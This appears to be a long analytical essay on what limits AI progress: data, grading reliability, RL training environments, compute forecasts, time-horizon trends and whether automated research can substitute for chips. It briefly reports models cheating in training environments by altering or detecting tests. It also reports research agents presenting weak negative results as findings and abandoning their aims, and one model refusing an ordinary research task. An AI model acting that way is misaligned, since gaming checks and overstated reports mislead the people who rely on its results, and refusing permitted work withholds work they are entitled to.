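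Shumailov and colleagues showed a similar decline in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the damage was minor.

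Keeping all the earlier data works better still. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proved for a simple statistical model that error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its first-generation value. The paper's experiments with small language models followed the same pattern.

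Accumulating data prevents collapse, but a model needs new information to improve. A grader can supply that information by rejecting wrong answers, so the developer trains only on the rest. The grader has to be very reliable when the task is hard. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are right, assuming the grader never rejects a right one.

| Attempts that are right | Grader accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
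|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 33% | 83% |

A grader that is good enough for easy problems can therefore fill the training set with wrong answers to hard ones. Proof checkers and well-designed software tests come close to the last column, but a person skimming an essay does not.

### How companies build a training environment

Reinforcement learning uses graders directly. The task, the software in which the model works and the grader together form a training environment. For a programming task, a builder might proceed as follows:

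1. Copy a real software project as it stood before someone fixed a known fault.
2. Package it with everything it needs to run, so that thousands of copies behave identically.
3. Describe the fault without giving away the solution.
4. Write hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on any correct repair.
5. Run current models on the task many times, look for ways in which they cheated, and revise the tests.

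The last step also shows whether the task is too easy or too hard. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With 64 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, the model solves the task at least once 47% of the time. At a 0.1% chance, that falls to 6%. As models improve, builders have to replace easy tasks with harder ones.

Dataconomy points out that environments are much harder to build than fixed datasets, because the builder has to allow for unpredictable actions. The work is harder still because a model might cheat, for example by altering the tests or writing code that recognises them. Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, based on 18 interviews with people at start-ups and AI laboratories, reports that such cheating was a top concern. It also reports growing demand for office tasks,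 such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets.

Frontier developers build some environments themselves and buy others. More than 35 companies sell them, according to SemiAnalysis. Some of these companies hire overseas programmers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise tasks such as ordering a meal. They charge about $20,000 per copy, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million, about as much as renting a gigawatt of computing capacity for five hours.

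Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimated that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Both figures could be right, since the first is for planned spending and the second is for existing contracts. Even $1 billion would only rent a gigawatt of computing capacity for about five weeks.

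Companies can make tasks cheaply by having a program generate variations, or they can pay engineers to make fewer tasks with better graders. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues for the second approach. Mechanize has a financial interest because it sells such tasks, but arithmetic supports the argument. If one long attempt at a task costs $1 and a developer runs 64 attempts in each of five rounds, the computing for that task costs $320. Saving $100 on the grader makes little sense if the grader's errors spoil the result.

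### Whether grading is now the lagging part

On this account, text has followed Hughes's pattern. Developers got round an expected shortage, and a lack of reliable grading then began to hold progress back. If so, models should have improved most where answers are easy to grade. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks without easy checks might not have sped up as much. But developers had targeted both subjects, so the faster progress could also reflect where they put their effort.

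Research is a harder test because success is difficult to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

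The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

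Some of this evidence counts against grading as the explanation. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. Those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents had this criticism but responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. But two rejected papers cannot show whether the AI reviewers would recognise good work, and a grader that rejects everything is useless for training.

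Human experts are unreliable graders of research too. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Early judgements can also mislead. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers, but that this advantage disappeared once experts had carried out the ideas. More reviewers would average out some of the noise, but they would not reveal any earlier which ideas work.

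Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. All three worked on the study of the two papers, so their view is not independent of it, and that study tested on a single date, so it cannot show that a gap is growing. Company data offer some support for their claim. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

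These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark figures from a broader index of model scores, and because employees choose which work to give a model. Real tasks also tend to involve unclear instructions and unfamiliar software, which can cause failures even when the result is easy to check.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has studied both kinds of task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models were still improving exponentially on checkable tasks. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology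 Review.

Yet models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still chose the priorities and judged the results. The rejected research papers also came from a model that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones.

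Unreliable grading probably slows progress on open-ended work but has not stopped it, and skills learned on checkable tasks seem to carry over in part. No one has shown that a shortage of text limited progress before unreliable grading did. In programming and mathematics, where graders are good, chips are a more plausible limit than data.

### Why data differs from chips and electricity

Because data can be copied, a company that buys a practice website can train every later model on it, and a seller can supply copies to several customers. This spreads the cost of good data over many models and makes restricting data a poor way for governments to control AI.

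Unlike memory or electrical transformers, data can also be produced with compute. One Nvidia B300 running a 70-billion-parameter model generates about 2,300 tokens a second, by the earlier estimate. At that rate, 100,000 of them could generate 400 trillion tokens, equal to the useful stock of public text, in 20 days. If a grader accepted only one token in 20, producing that much accepted text would take 400 days. Relieving a data shortage this way increases demand for chips, so it is harder when chips are scarce.

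More compute helps less when it takes a long time to find out whether an attempt succeeded. A program can test a thousand pieces of code in parallel, but a research direction may need months of work before anyone knows whether it was a good choice. Extra chips let a developer try more directions at once, but they don't produce the result of any one direction much sooner.

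## How much a compute slowdown would delay AI capabilities

A shortage of chips, memory or power leaves developers with less compute than they planned, and making up for scarce data takes extra compute. How much this delays AI progress depends on how far compute falls below its trend and how closely capabilities follow compute.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. They then used about 5 × 10^25 operations, so six more years of growth would give

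5 × 10^25 × 4^6 = about 2 × 10^29

That run would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each input would allow in 2030.

| Input | Available for one training run | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
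| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Network and chip delays | No fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible. In its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, it also expected growth to continue, and named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might change.

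The headline forecast looks sound so far. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, more than twice what the trend implied for that date. From there, growth of only threefold a year would reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. However, developers publish so little about their newest models that outsiders cannot tell whether the largest training runs of 2026 are on trend.

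The forecast for chip production was also good. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made to grow 30 to 100% a year and their speed to rise 44% a year, which together imply 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth in computing power a year. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the actual figure since 2024 is about 2.5-fold. Other details of the forecast turned out differently.

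| Expectation in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Packaging and HBM limit chip output; logic wafers probably do not | Memory is very scarce, but so is 3-nanometre logic |
| Electrical transformers take up to 2 years to arrive | 4 to 5 years |
| About 30 GW of US data centre capacity for AI in 2030 | Patel expected the US to add about 20 GW in 2026 alone |

Ranking power first was reasonable for 2025, but chip components have since become the tighter limit. Epoch AI partly foresaw this when it wrote that power might be easier to expand because the energy industry is less concentrated. Its estimate was low because it deliberately assumed that construction would not exceed what utilities and analysts forecast.

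Epoch AI supposed that one company might hold a third of AI data centre capacity and put 80% of it into a single training run. The 80% figure is the assumption that has held up worst. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, based on a later Epoch AI estimate. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

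### How long frontier developers can outgrow the industry

OpenAI disclosed that its data centre capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the later figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and estimates that Anthropic probably had more than a million. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes time. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute. Including xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta, the share was probably still less than half.

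OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. If they started with 20% at the end of 2025 and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share after t years would be

20% × (4/3)^t

It would double to 40% in 2.4 years (mid-2028) and reach 80% in 4.8 years (late 2030). Small changes in the growth rates would move these dates a lot.

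| Growth of the two companies | Growth of world total | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Recent data do not settle which row is closest. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips usually give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so spending growth may be a fair guide to compute growth for now. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing only 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will slow towards that rate.

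The 2030 forecast depends on whether compute grows fourfold or 2.5-fold a year. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If the run used a tenth of OpenAI's chips, the company would need a total of about 200 million, over 100 times as many as it had at the end of 2025. It would have them in mid-2029 if its compute grew fourfold a year, but not until early 2031 at 2.5-fold. Using a larger share of its chips for the run would make both dates earlier.

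Once frontier developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as total chip production. The supply of EUV machines may limit that production around 2030. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

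Epoch AI does not expect progress to hit a "wall" at that point. New chips add to those already running, so total compute keeps growing even when sales stop growing. If the world's stock of compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and sales then stayed level, with no chips retired, the stock would still grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. Developers could also keep doing research with the chips they had.

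The estimates of each developer's share are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) infers most of them from power capacity and spending, and describes those for Google DeepMind and Meta as especially uncertain. The figure for OpenAI excludes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add 25% to the total. Shares also change when one developer rents chips from another. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which increases Anthropic's share without reducing the total available to frontier developers.

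If AI developers try to keep up with customer demand, their compute for research will grow more slowly than their total compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

### From compute to time horizons

To turn a compute forecast into dates, forecasters need a measure of capability that follows a steady trend. Many use METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR expected limits on compute to slow this growth somewhat, but thought more work on algorithms would make up part of the loss.

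Whitfill and colleagues built a model of the link between compute and time horizons:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. Because ideas get harder to find, efficiency grows steadily only if compute for experiments does too.
3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, both training compute and efficiency grow in step with that total.

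The result is

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the percentage rise in efficiency from 1% more compute for experiments. Growth here means the number of doublings a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the horizon grows about 3.4-fold. A seven-month doubling time gives 3.3-fold, so the formula fits the period from 2019 to 2025 well.

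Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Compute growth halves, for example, when it falls from fourfold to twofold a year, because compute then doubles once a year instead of twice.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. The model predicts that horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales is a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for how each model divided its compute between size and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line. If that bend is real, slower compute growth would cause longer delays than the main forecast.

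Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, which AI systems reach only on shorter tasks, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

The most questionable assumption is that compute alone limits research. If AI systems could do research without needing much more compute for experiments, the link between compute and capabilities would weaken. Adding human researchers would weaken it less. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if the number of staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

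### The same calculation at the pace of late 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which means they grow tenfold a year. If the ratio of compute growth to horizon growth were the same as from 2019 to 2025, compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year to explain this. Neither chip sales nor developers' spending is growing nearly that fast.

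Something other than the quantity of compute has therefore sped up progress. Epoch AI found that the acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems doing research. An early-2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. METR's trend showed no such slowdown by November.

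A new forecast has to start from the faster pace. The longest time horizon METR has measured for a public model is about 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers. In the table, that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or every 7.2 months if compute growth halves. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon | Date with no slowdown | Delay if compute growth halves now | Delay if it halves in November 2028 |
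|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | September 2027 | 9 months | None |
| 1 working year | October 2028 | 22 months | None |
| 10 working years | October 2029 | 34 months | 10 months |

The timing of a compute slowdown matters as much as its size. Frontier developers can probably keep increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole for another two years or more. At the present pace, models would in that time become able to complete tasks that take a person a working year. A shortage that reached these developers only in 2029 would delay later capabilities but not that one. If compute growth halved immediately, the length of tasks that models can complete would double roughly every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025.

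The dates are less certain than they appear in the table. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would move each date by about four months.

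The gap between benchmarks and real work is a bigger concern. Closing the 33-fold gap that Naam estimated for OpenAI would take five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. It would take longer if horizons on real work keep growing more slowly than on benchmarks. The dates in the table are therefore best read as dates for well-specified software tasks.

### Whether efficiency gains can replace chips

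The main objection to these delay estimates is that developers need less compute each year for the same result. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

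That figure measures the cost of running a model at a level that some model has already reached. If developers could use all of the gain to build better models, it would far outweigh a slowdown in chip supply, but reaching a new level first may still take the largest training run a company can afford. Estimates also vary widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

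Part of the fall comes from better hardware. According to Li's figures in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, each unit of rated compute could do about 1.8 times as much work for AI agents as a year earlier. Cheaper inference helps research indirectly, because serving the same customers takes fewer chips, leaving more for research. That benefit disappears if demand grows faster than efficiency, as Sevilla's estimates suggest it may.

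Whitfill and colleagues infer that training algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a range of roughly 2 to 37. The objection depends on whether such gains would continue without more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together, those tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017.

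They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that replaced them, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Reaching a modest level of accuracy took 7.9 times as much compute with an LSTM, and reaching a higher one took 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 gave these gains:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Grows with compute? |
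|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes studied | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

The two largest improvements, which grow with compute, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. With a small budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. A developer whose compute stopped growing would keep the gains it already had, but the two largest would stop increasing.

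Gundlach and colleagues show that estimates of algorithmic progress can mislead forecasters because they depend on the baseline used. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers with one fixed improvement that always doubles efficiency. Its algorithms stay the same, yet they appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Scarce compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that works best at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

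The models tested had at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the scale of the experiments. The study covers only the period before reasoning models, which were worth a tenfold increase in training compute by one estimate it cites. It also includes no experiments on better data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it became scarce, they might look for methods that work at the scale they had. The same paper gives an extreme version of the opposite case:

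capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both equal 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T also rises. This is the fixed-proportions rule again, with ideas as the input that piles up.

The choice between these views matters more than the exact size of the efficiency gain. The next table assumes that compute has been growing fourfold a year and that this growth and efficiency gains together account for the current doubling time of 3.6 months.

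| Efficiency gains | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Delay to a 1-working-year horizon | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year, unaffected by compute | 4.4 months | 5 months | 5.5 months |
| 3.5-fold a year, unaffected | 4.9 months | 8 months | 7.6 months |
| 3.5-fold a year, with 88% of the gains slowing in step with compute | 6.8 months | 20 months | About 5 years |
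| All gains slow in step with compute | 7.2 months | 22 months | Keeps lengthening |

The third row has the best support for the first stage of training, though only from small experiments. Reinforcement learning may be closer to the second row, since progress has sped up without a matching rise in compute, but nobody has published a comparable test of how its gains depend on scale. If compute growth halved now, a delay of about a year is a reasonable middle estimate. If compute growth stopped completely, no middle estimate would be useful, because horizons could keep doubling about every eight months or almost stop growing.

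## Whether automated AI research can make up for scarce compute

Forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing differ widely, partly because AI systems have begun to do AI research. With almost unlimited research labour, developers might find efficiency gains much faster on the chips they already have. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Sceptics expect such an acceleration to stall because researchers need experiments to test their ideas, and a fixed supply of chips limits how many they can run.

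### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

The disagreement can be stated in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour. The table uses the constant-elasticity function with equal weights on the two. Compute stays fixed while labour grows, and a result of 2 means research goes twice as fast as now.

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
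|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | None |

With a hundred times the labour, research goes twice as fast if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, and 35 times as fast if it is 2.58. At σ = 0.5, the maximum speedup from adding labour also depends on the initial weight of each input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute had the remaining weight of two thirds, research could go at most 1.5 times as fast. If labour were the scarcer input today and had a weight of four fifths, the maximum would be 5 times.

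Faster progress does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because new ideas tend to get harder to find. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if σ is above 1, an explosion can happen as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

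Some economic models omit compute scarcity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, studies when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future research.

### What AI companies' budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the way AI companies had divided their spending. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible should follow

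ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ measures how strongly companies switch to compute as it becomes cheaper relative to staff. This calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible under the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for fixed proportions.

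The same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages double and the price of compute falls to a tenth, while research compute per employee and the size of the largest training run both grow a thousandfold.

- **Raw compute:** It has become 20 times cheaper relative to staff, and the company uses 1,000 times as much per employee. That gives σ = ln 1,000 / ln 20 = 2.3.
- **Near-frontier experiments:** Each one has become 50 times more expensive relative to staff, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. That gives σ = 0.

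The choice between the two estimates depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data cannot settle this, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, which also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the true ratio was probably much higher that year. The error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

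| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. But the last estimate for raw compute is slightly below 1, and a ceiling appears at values below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, called the findings inconclusive.

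### Whether small experiments are enough

Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) starts from estimates for other parts of the economy, which correspond to a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87 and therefore a ceiling of between 2 and 100. Davidson expects a higher σ in AI research because a company with plenty of labour could run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. It could also choose experiments more carefully, stop the failures early and make all its code more efficient.

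The economic estimates also leave out the effect of more capable workers. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median answer was six times. Most of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a hundredfold rise is little better than guesswork.

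Davidson adds that experiments come to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation provides a counterargument. Efficiency gains also improve the models produced by the largest training runs, but a company with enough chips for ten full-size runs a year can still do only ten.

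Both sides therefore need to know how well small runs predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments. This large gain comes only once and leaves σ unchanged. To escape the limit permanently, researchers would have to keep finding ways to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs.

Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the supply of compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. However, frontier developers have been taking a larger share of the chips, so the world total is a poor guide to how many experiments one developer can run.

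The work of Gundlach and colleagues supports both sides. A developer that tested ideas at only one small size could have thrown out the methods whose gains grow with scale. But they detected that growth in small models, so small experiments can reveal such methods if researchers design them to measure it. Only a large run can confirm that the trend continues.

Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Algorithms have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold improvement would take nine years, so research would have to go more than nine times as fast. Under the formula with equal weights, this speed-up would require 85 times the labour if σ is 1 and about 550 times if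 σ is 0.83, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If σ is 0.7, no amount of labour would be enough.

### How well models choose experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested Davidson's claim that better choices can save experimental compute. They set eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model or person under test described each experiment, and a separate coding agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

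If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on the seven tasks it attempted (it refused the eighth), with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

For a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, a 2.3-fold gain across all its experiments would equal about seven months of growth. But the multiplier measures time saved on one chip running experiments in sequence. A company with half as many chips might not get the same results, because the results of one experiment cannot inform others running at the same time.

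Final scores, measured against the experts' results, doubled only every 14.6 months, and their growth did not accelerate. The likely explanation is that extra compute adds little to the score late in an attempt, so a slightly better result counts as a large saving in compute. A developer that wants a given result sooner would gain more from such savings than one that wants a result nobody has reached.

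The tasks were also easier to score than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt the harder version. None of the experts' submissions, and none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, contained a component new to the research literature. The tasks did not include choosing which problem to work on. Every experiment ran on a single H100, so it is unclear whether the results would hold in a frontier training run.

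When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the extra thinking replaced some experiments. The model became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the total cost rose 53%. The interval on the efficiency estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain. Developers can also skip experiments whose results they can already predict, and models are getting better at predicting experiment scores. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible accuracy, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by October 2030.

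*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would accelerate by itself only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises models' scores on many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it seems to be rising. On TasteVal's recent trend, each point makes experimental compute about 16% more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this could sustain an acceleration if AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people. If a third still went to people, the 16% gain would be too small once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments probably already take more than that, judging by OpenAI's use of compute in 2024.

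### Coding agents at OpenAI

Research labour inside OpenAI is growing much faster than compute. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of these agents at the prices outside customers pay. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The underlying figures come from OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research staff used more than $600 of model time a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Much of the growth came in one jump in late July, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, monthly doubling may not last.

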